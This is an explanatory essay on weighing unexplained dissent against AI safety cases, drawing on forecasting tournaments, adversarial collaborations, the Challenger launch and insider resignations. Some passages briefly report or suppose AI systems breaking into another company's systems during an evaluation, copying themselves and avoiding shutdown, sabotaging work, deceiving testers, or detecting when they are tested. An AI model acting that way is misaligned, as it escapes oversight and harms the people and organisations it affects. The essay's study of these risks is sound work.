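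Reviewers of whole safety cases see far fewer outcomes, but a developer can still start tallying their judgments. Grove and Meehl suggested that a clinic could check a prediction formula by counting its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. A safety reviewer who judged only complete cases might take decades to reach that number. She would get there sooner if she also made smaller predictions, such as whether a new system will pass a particular hacking test or whether an outside team will get past its safeguards. Her record on these would show whether she understands the systems she reviews, though even a good record would not prove that she can foresee a catastrophe.

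Kahneman and Klein thought people should continue to supervise even a successful algorithm, in case conditions change. They also cited evidence that people become more passive and less watchful when an algorithm makes the decisions. A long and impressive safety case might affect reviewers in the same way. If nine reviewers accept it and one is uneasy, the official should find out whether the nine looked for problems themselves or assumed the case already covered them.

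### A checklist for judging a dissenter

An official who has an unexplained doubt in front of him can ask four questions about the person it comes from.

1. Does she know something relevant that the model leaves out? If it is a fact that other people can check and that would change the outcome almost by itself, he should overrule the model. If she cannot say what it is, he can ask which past cases this one reminds her of.
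2. Has she had prompt, clear feedback on this kind of judgment? Years in the job are not enough, and feedback on a neighbouring task counts for much less.
3. How often was she right when she disagreed with a model or a formal argument? Her record has to include the disagreements she lost. Her overall accuracy may say little, because most of it could come from easy cases in which everyone agreed.
4. Is the model outside the range in which people have tested it? A new type of system, user or attack weakens the model's claim to be more reliable than she is. It may weaken her claim too, if all her experience comes from the old type.

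A penetration tester who doubts a cyber inability case could do well on all four. She may know of an attack method that the evaluators did not try, she gets quick feedback, and her employer may have records of when she was right. If the developer tested only an older version of the system, the results are also a poor guide to the new one. She has neither feedback nor a record on whether a rogue AI system could disempower humanity. She might still know a relevant fact about network security, though, and the official should ask for it.

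## How intuitions about AI risk have fared so far

Nobody can yet check forecasts about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. But people who disagree about that have also made shorter-term predictions, some of which can now be checked. The results are better evidence of how well people judged the speed of AI progress than of how well they judged its dangers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

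From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI and other fields relevant to existential risk estimated the chances of global disasters and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations.

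Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, it used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more if those predictions were accurate. People who do well at this also tend to make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they are better at long-range ones.

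| Median estimate by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 (extinction) | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

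The gap may not be due only to differences in AI knowledge and forecasting skill, because the two groups also differed in other ways. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and AI risk is a major concern in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

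People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Part of a person's estimate for AI may therefore reflect how dangerous she thinks the world is in general. That view could be reasonable, for example if she has good grounds to think governments handle emergencies badly. But it belongs in an official's starting estimate and is not new evidence about AI.

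The participants who best predicted other people's answers, and so had the highest reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of every risk. This would favour the sceptics if reciprocal scores were a good guide to accuracy over a century. However, the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

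The wording of a question can also change the answer. In the institute's public survey about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it for them. A reader with a small figure in mind can check it by writing it both ways. If 0.38% seems reasonable to her but 1 in 260 seems alarming, she hasn't yet settled on an estimate.

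### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned how well AI systems would do on tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

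| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts had given each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. A combined ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress is easier to defend than the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying them assumes that the results are independent, and they are far from independent because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

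The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect more from technology in their own fields, which would explain why they did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology.

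Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

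#### What the scores discredit

The scores are evidence against one intuition, that AI would improve slowly. In 2022 some teams defended low estimates by noting that forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. They were right about the record, but this time the forecasts underestimated progress instead of overestimating it. Anyone who rejects a risk argument because AI progress always falls short of forecasts now has to explain why it exceeded them between 2022 and 2025.

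The scores are much weaker evidence against the belief that powerful AI would leave humanity alive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So even with the timing settled, the superforecasters thought extinction much less likely than the experts did. The superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's six premises followed the same pattern. They were more worried than he was that people would build dangerous systems, but far less worried about what those systems would then do.

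The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks, so the two sides' equal accuracy neither vindicates the sceptics nor settles the argument. One likely reason is that the participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions. Events up to 2025 can't show which side is right about 2100 if both sides expected nearly the same events.

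The next set of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts made since then

In 2025 the institute began monthly surveys of a new panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers had given a later median date, about 2054, for a feat of this kind.

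*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he had an interest in this result, but he also reported his own errors. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September.

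Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd noted that he and most other forecasters had correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a test on which forecasters overestimated the models. The correct economic forecasts support the sceptics a little, who doubt that capable systems will quickly transform or destroy the world outside the test.

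The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts. The panel rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 between mid-2025 and spring 2026, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. If AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters were too slow at first, but it counts in their favour that they then responded to evidence as they should and moved further than the experts.

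Estimates of catastrophe are harder to compare over time. In May and June 2026 the panel's experts gave AI a 5% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, whereas the tournament's AI experts had said 12% in 2022. The institute recruited different people for each, and estimates depend heavily on which experts are asked, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

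In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's experts put the chance of such a catastrophe at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public, so these superforecasters do not expect the technology to be harmless.

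AI models now make such forecasts too. In September 2026, four leading models gave a median 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July. But for models, as for superforecasters, accuracy on short-term questions is little evidence of accuracy about 2100. The models have also learned from the same published arguments as everyone else, so an official should not treat their figure as an independent opinion.

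### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics read, made forecasts and argued. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

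The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their estimates.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both groups' median forecasts put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at close to 90%. But the groups differed over how soon AI would be far beyond human ability in every field, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These are forecasts and causal claims, the types of premise that Koçak's podcast study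 found at the root of most disagreements about existential risk.

Much of the disagreement was also about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a wider range of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. So some sceptics who seemed to be saying "this won't happen" meant "this won't happen soon", and many sceptics found even their own low figures worrying. Someone recording a dissent should ask whether the dissenter doubts that the outcome will happen at all or only that it will happen soon.

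#### Distrust of theory

The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments than the sceptics, who doubted that such arguments help with forecasting. One reader of the summary asked whether the concerned group trusted long arguments on other subjects, because if they did so only for AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another replied that the concerned group had to rely on such arguments because they were predicting a break with the past and needed to explain why it would happen, whereas a sceptic could point to the past.

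A third accepted this but thought it didn't help, because long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong. This one had failed to persuade careful people with good forecasting records, and he considered that an extremely strong sign that it was not good enough. The sign is weaker than he supposed, because the sceptics distrusted this whole type of argument, and eight weeks of it would probably not have moved them whether or not the risk was real.

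#### What would change the sceptics' minds

The sceptics said they would revise their views if people demonstrated dangerous capabilities in real systems. One of the strongest short-term questions the groups identified was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself unaided and avoid shutdown. In mid-2026 METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation, which is the kind of event the sceptics had named.

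That does not settle the question as the groups wrote it. One reader of Rosenberg and colleagues' post found parts of the definitions confusing and thought one of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others. The panel's latest published risk estimates date from before the incident, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's estimate. An official who hears from a sceptic of this kind can ask her whether the incident changed hers, and by how much. If she says it was not the demonstration she had in mind, she should be able to describe what would count as one.

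Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that even a clear answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap between the two groups by only about 1.2 of its 22.7 percentage points. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds, but that will not help if everyone waits for others to change first.

The team published its findings in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Such stubbornness is not limited to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Most of those scholars could at least run an experiment together, whereas disagreements about the year 2100 can't be tested that way.

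### Surprise at what one already expected

Unlike forecasters whose beliefs led them to underestimate AI, Carlsmith noticed that his beliefs had been roughly right but his gut feelings hadn't matched them. He had expected language models to improve quickly and had no theory that progress would stall. When he first used one of the new models in 2023, part of him was still surprised, and he became more worried.

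Something similar happened with a paper about 25 AI agents that organised a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town. Reading it made him feel that he was more likely to be living in a simulation. But a year earlier, he would have said he was very likely to see such a thing one day. He had learned almost nothing new, so his intuition must not have fully reflected information he already had.

A dissenter can check herself for the same mistake by imagining the AI systems she expects to exist in five years and asking whether she would still find the risk argument absurd. If seeing them would weaken her disbelief, that disbelief deserves little weight today, because she already expects those systems to exist.

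#### A test with numbers

Carlsmith's version of this check uses the rule of probability that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. If she expects that average to be higher than her current credence, she should raise her credence now.

Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance but thinks it 60% likely that she will one day raise her estimate to 2%. Even if it falls to zero in every other case, the average is 0.6 × 2%, or 1.2%, so her estimate should already be at least that high. To stay at 1%, she must think it at most 50% likely that she will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that she will ever reach 10%. In general, the chance that a probability estimate will ever reach *x* times its current value should be at most 1 in *x*.

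The rule is very demanding for people with tiny estimates. Someone who accepts Thorstad's old figure of one in five million must think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that she will ever consider the risk to be 1%. If a new model then makes her feel that the risk might be about 1%, either something extremely unlikely has happened or she never believed her original number.

People who say they are waiting for better evidence should already account for the chance that it will arrive. A reader might put the risk below 0.1% because no leading journal has published the argument. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and that publication would raise her estimate above 1%, her estimate should already be above 0.1%.

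The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration face a similar constraint. A person who gives a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 can raise her estimate of catastrophe to only about 0.13% when powerful AI arrives, because she already expected it to arrive. She could justify a larger rise if the AI came decades earlier or behaved worse than she expected.

#### When growing worry is reasonable

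The rule allows a predictable rise in a credence but limits how large that rise can be expected to be. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to Katja Grace, of someone travelling down a river. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. If the river is safe, there will be a sign a mile ahead. She expects to see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%.

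Some sceptics about AI are in this position. They expect powerful AI to arrive, give it a small chance of causing a disaster, and don't expect to learn in advance whether it will. They can reasonably expect to grow somewhat more worried and then, most likely, relieved. But the traveller's estimate of her chance of dying rises by only two percentage points. The missing sign cannot justify a sudden jump to 50%.

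#### When the gut is right

Carlsmith thought people should take their intuitions seriously, because a gut feeling can be right when explicit reasoning is wrong. He thought that someone who claims to believe a conclusion but neither feels nor acts as if it were true should stop and ask why. He also warned that people who urge others to disregard a gut feeling are sometimes trying to get past a useful defence. His own gut feelings about AI were a poor guide mainly because they were slow to respond to anything he had not seen for himself. That weakness would be no reason to dismiss a reviewer's unease about a system she has been using for months.

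The test also assumes that the later judgment will be better than the present one. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self because he will have seen more by then. He applies this in both directions, so if he meets a very advanced system and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should take that as evidence too, rather than assume he has become complacent.

### Scrutiny for people who worry

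The same arithmetic applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone must think there is at most a 1% chance that her confidence will ever fall to 99%. Very few people can honestly say that no discovery in the coming years is likely to give them that much hope.

Carlsmith also objected to a standard he once overheard from someone worried about AI, who would accept experimental results as a reason for concern but only theoretical arguments as reassurance. If a system that deceives its testers should raise an estimate of AI risk, a long run of systems that could have deceived their testers but didn't should lower it. Carlsmith accepted that some dangers might give little warning, so the reduction may be small, but it cannot be zero.

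People who worry about AI risk can also have personal reasons for their belief. The reader who was unimpressed by long arguments pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, and that stories of doom and salvation have always given people a sense of meaning. He thought superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, though he conceded that they might have their own biases. A forecaster who has built a reputation on expecting little change does have something to lose. Such motives are a reason to check estimates on either side more carefully, but they cannot show that an estimate is wrong.

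A better check is to ask worried people what would change their minds, as one would ask sceptics. The concerned participants in 2023 said they would be less worried if AI kept improving until 2030 and evaluators still found no system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown.

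## Deciding when the doubt cannot be explained

A reviewer can map an argument, check its probabilities, question its author and still have a doubt she can't explain. The official responsible for the release then has to decide what to do, and he may have good reason to wait even if he thinks she is probably wrong.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued against launching in cold weather.

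The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes what the engineers knew. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). In the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints had been at 53°F (12°C). When the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly inspected the boosters from that flight, he found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. He reasoned that cold rubber is harder and would seal the joint more slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed too slowly, the second might not work either. He had already warned his managers in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that they were "in jeopardy of losing a flight".

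During a conference call with NASA, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had much more of it. He had no further data, although he had been trying since October to get measurements of how well the rings sprang back.

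Thiokol still recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against the company's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour to talk among themselves. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager told Bob Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol approved the launch.

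Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but that night its staff felt they had to prove the opposite. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Nobody had launched in such cold, so nobody could prove that it would work either, and the decision depended on which side had to provide the proof.

The warning also weakened as it passed from person to person. After an earlier call that evening, one NASA manager, Judson Lovingood, thought Thiokol wanted a delay, while another, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions. Reinartz discussed the concerns with the head of his own NASA centre, but chose not to pass them on to the managers responsible for the launch. The commission concluded that the people who made the final decision would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. A dissenter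 who can't fully explain her doubt should at least say clearly what she wants people to do.

The *Challenger* disaster is a strong argument against ignoring a doubt because nobody has quantified it. It is weaker support for trusting a feeling that nobody can explain, because Boisjoly could say which part might fail, how, and in what conditions. His objection that the earlier flights did not show the seals would work at 26°F would have been a good defeater in a safety case.

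#### Managers' and engineers' estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of a disaster ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

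The engineers disagreed. For a failure caused by the shuttle's main engines, NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. Management's figure was 1 in 100,000, and an independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. An official who had asked only Rocketdyne would have heard a figure closer to management's, which was 10 times lower, than to the independent engineer's, which was 100 to 200 times higher.

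NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

The managers' low figure also made the engineers' warning look unimportant. Suppose a disaster is as bad as 500 delays, and the cold triples the usual risk. If the usual risk is 1 in 100, removing the extra risk by waiting for warmer weather is worth ten delays. If the usual risk is 1 in 100,000, removing the extra risk is worth only a hundredth of a delay. Managers who believed their own figure could have accepted that the cold was dangerous and still seen little reason to wait.

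### Famous dissents are a selected sample

People remember Boisjoly because the shuttle exploded. They rarely hear about engineers who objected to a launch that then went well, so famous cases make dissent seem more reliable than it is.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 launches would end in disaster. Engineers object before 8 of those 10, but also before 200 of the 990 safe launches. A historian who studies only the disasters finds that engineers warned of 80% of them. But an official who hears an objection before a launch should estimate the risk of disaster at only about 4%, because 8 of the 208 launches with objections end in disaster. That is still about four times the 1% risk for all launches, and it may well be enough to postpone a launch with seven people on board, even though most objections come before safe flights.

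In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery*. They worried that foam might break off its fuel tank, as it had in the 2003 *Columbia* disaster. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and *Discovery* returned safely. This does not prove the dissenters wrong, since a launch with a 4% risk will usually succeed. But anyone who counts *Challenger* in favour of dissent should also count less famous cases like this one.

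### Six ways to respond

An official with an unexplained doubt has more choices than accepting or rejecting it.

| Option | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed and record the doubt | It is cheap, and people can later check who was right | It does not reduce the risk |
| Widen the range around the estimate | It shows how uncertain the figure is | It may not help anyone decide |
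| Make a limited adjustment | The dissent counts, but cannot decide the matter alone | The limit is partly arbitrary |
| Run a test the dissenter chooses | It may reveal what she has noticed | She may not know what to test |
| Delay | People have time to find and fix the problem | It is a waste if nobody uses the time |
| Set a trigger for review | It allows a release while the official keeps watching | The first warning may be the disaster itself |

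Recording a doubt helps only if the decision-makers see the record. Six months before the *Challenger* accident, NASA formally restricted shuttle launches because of damage to an O-ring. The booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the restriction six times in a row, and the most senior managers knew about neither the restriction nor the waivers. Each successful flight also made the next waiver seem safer. Managers noted that the damage reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody fully understood them. An official who accepts a residual doubt should therefore set an end date for the acceptance.

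Widening the range can raise the average even when the middle figure stays the same. If an official who thought the risk was 0.1% now considers 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally likely, the middle figure is still 0.1%, but the average, which he needs to compare costs, rises to 0.37%.

For a limited adjustment, the official decides in advance how far an unexplained doubt can move his estimate. He might let it double the estimated risk at most, unless the dissenter's record justifies more. This keeps him from giving a confident or senior person too much influence or ignoring a quiet one.

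People can often find an example of a problem before they can explain it, which is a good reason to let the dissenter choose a test. A reviewer who feels uneasy about an AI system might ask for two days to try it on tasks of her own. She and the developer should agree beforehand on what result would satisfy her, because otherwise either of them could dismiss a result they didn't like.

A trigger for review is most useful when people can reverse the release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if, for example, a customer reports that the model has broken into a network. A developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, cannot get them back. The official should also name the person who will act on the trigger and say how quickly.

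### A decision with numbers

Suppose an AI system would do 1,000 units of harm if it went wrong, and delaying its release to find and fix any problem would do 2 units of harm. The estimated risk in its safety case is 0.1%, so the expected harm of releasing it now is 1 unit, which is less than the harm of delay. A reviewer then disagrees but can't explain why. If her disagreement triples the estimated risk to 0.3%, the expected harm of release rises to 3 units, and delay becomes the better choice.

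The official still thinks there is a 99.7% chance that the release would do no harm. He can tell the reviewer that she is probably wrong and delay anyway, because a mistaken release would be 500 times as bad as a mistaken delay.

He only has to judge whether her dissent at least doubles the stated risk of 0.1%, because release and delay are equally good choices at 0.2%. If her dissent has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the risk rises to about 0.15%, and he should release the system. If the safety case had credibly supported a risk of 0.01%, her dissent would need to multiply it by about 20 to reach the same threshold, which is far more than an unexplained doubt can usually justify.

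These figures apply only if a delay removes all the risk. If it removed only half, the official would lose 2 units to the delay and still face 1.5 units of expected harm, for a total of 3.5, compared with 3 for releasing now. At a risk of 0.3%, a delay is worthwhile only if it removes more than two-thirds of the risk. Before agreeing to wait, he should ask what people will do with the time.

A test may be better than either choice. Suppose the reviewer proposes one that costs 0.5 units, detects a problem in 80% of the systems that would cause harm, and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. The official will delay only if the test reports a problem.

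| Choice | Expected cost if the risk is 0.1% | Expected cost if the risk is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Delay | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Test, and delay only if it finds a problem | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The developer gives the dissent no weight, and the reviewer thinks it should triple the risk estimate. Running the test is the cheapest option in both columns, so they can agree to run it without settling their disagreement.

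### How this reasoning can block anything

Anyone can use the same calculation to stop a release by describing a large enough harm. If the harm were a million units instead of 1,000, any risk above 0.0002% would justify the delay. Hardly any safety case could credibly support a lower risk estimate, because the case itself might contain a mistake.

A dissenter can also object repeatedly. Ten delays that each lose 2 units add up to a loss of 20 units, which equals the expected loss from a 2% risk of the original harm. If she would object regardless of what anyone found, her doubts have a likelihood ratio of 1.

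The official can guard against this by estimating the losses before he knows who objects and including the harm that a delay might do. People may need the system to diagnose an illness or fix a security flaw. If withholding it has a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss from delay rises from 2 units to 3, so delay is no better than release even after the reviewer has tripled the estimated risk. Vague fears of delay should face the same scrutiny as vague fears of release, since developers can invent fears as easily as dissenters can.

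He can also refuse to delay a second time because of the same doubt. Suppose he runs the reviewer's test and it finds nothing. His estimate of the risk falls from 0.3% to about 0.07%, which is lower than the safety case's original figure. Her feeling may be as strong as before, but he has already counted it. To justify another delay, she would need a new observation or a reason to think the test was poor.

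### Formal dissent procedures

Some organisations give staff a formal way to object, so that the person they disagree with can't end the discussion. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a differing professional opinion against an established agency position. She describes the agency's view, her own view and the possible consequences of ignoring hers. A panel then reviews the dispute, with one member chosen from a list she suggests. A senior manager reads the panel's report and makes a decision, which the employee can appeal.

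NASA's procedure recognises that people can disagree with a decision and still support it. Someone who can't support it may file a formal dissent. The dissenter and the decision-maker write down the facts they agree on and explain where they differ, then take the dispute to the next level of management and, if necessary, to the head of the agency. This addresses the failure before *Challenger*, when the engineers' warning never reached the managers responsible for the launch. The two officials who opposed the *Discovery* launch in 2006 recorded their objection but did not appeal Griffin's decision. They thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle, because the crew could have waited on the International Space Station for rescue if foam had damaged the shuttle.

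It is hard to tell from outcomes whether such procedures work. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. A panel disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal. There may never be an earthquake strong enough to show who was right. The number of dissents that succeed is also a poor measure, because a low number could mean the agency makes good decisions or ignores its staff. People can more easily check whether the reviewers were independent, whether they answered the actual objection and whether they finished before the decision became irreversible.

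Both procedures suit someone like Boisjoly, who had an argument but not enough authority. They are less useful to a reviewer who cannot explain her doubt. As with a vague defeater, an organisation could let her record a provisional dissent, provided she specifies the test or the length of delay she wants.

AI developers have started to publish some disagreements with their risk arguments. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, along with a review by METR. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not accept all of Anthropic's arguments. This is the reverse of intuitive dissent. It is useful to an official because a conclusion that outsiders support with their own reasons is less likely to depend on a single mistake. Such reports would be more informative if they also gave the number of reviewers, how many disagreed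 and what the dissenters wanted the developer to do.

### Resignations by insiders

Employees can also dissent publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. Coxon thought researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

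Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

#### Low risk now and 10% within a decade

Hubinger also considers the risk from current models low, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. He worries mainly about AI improving itself, which he thinks is happening faster than people expected.

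These views are consistent. If the risk were zero for three years and then 1.5% a year for the next seven, the risk over the decade would total about 10%. An official deciding whether to release a current model should therefore not use Hubinger's 10% as the risk of releasing it. The 10% matters much more to a government deciding whether companies should be free to build later models. It would also matter to a release decision if the current model could do much of the work of building its successors, and a safety case that covered only direct harm from the model would leave this out.

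#### Incentives

Critics often say that people at AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful or to win regulations that favour them. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the reporter Amrith Ramkumar named David Sacks, who advises the US president on AI, as one of these critics. Ramkumar thought the charge was harder to make against Coxon because Coxon had left the industry.

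Coxon gave up money to do so. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but a slowdown in AI development would probably make those less valuable. His choice is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

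#### Private knowledge

Insiders may know something the public does not. Curi, Mills and Fried argue in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that it would be reckless to dismiss people who have seen unreleased models. This is a reason to ask what they saw. A decisive fact would be a "broken leg", meaning a fact the formal model leaves out that justifies overriding it, and it could change an official's mind even if it came from someone with no forecasting record.

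Coxon's public statements contain little of this kind. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in future. He also said that models now detect when people are testing them, but developers had already reported this publicly. His fear about competition is a causal argument that outsiders can assess. An insider may know more than he can legally publish, so a regulator could offer to hear the details in confidence. An official should not assume that such details exist until someone provides them.

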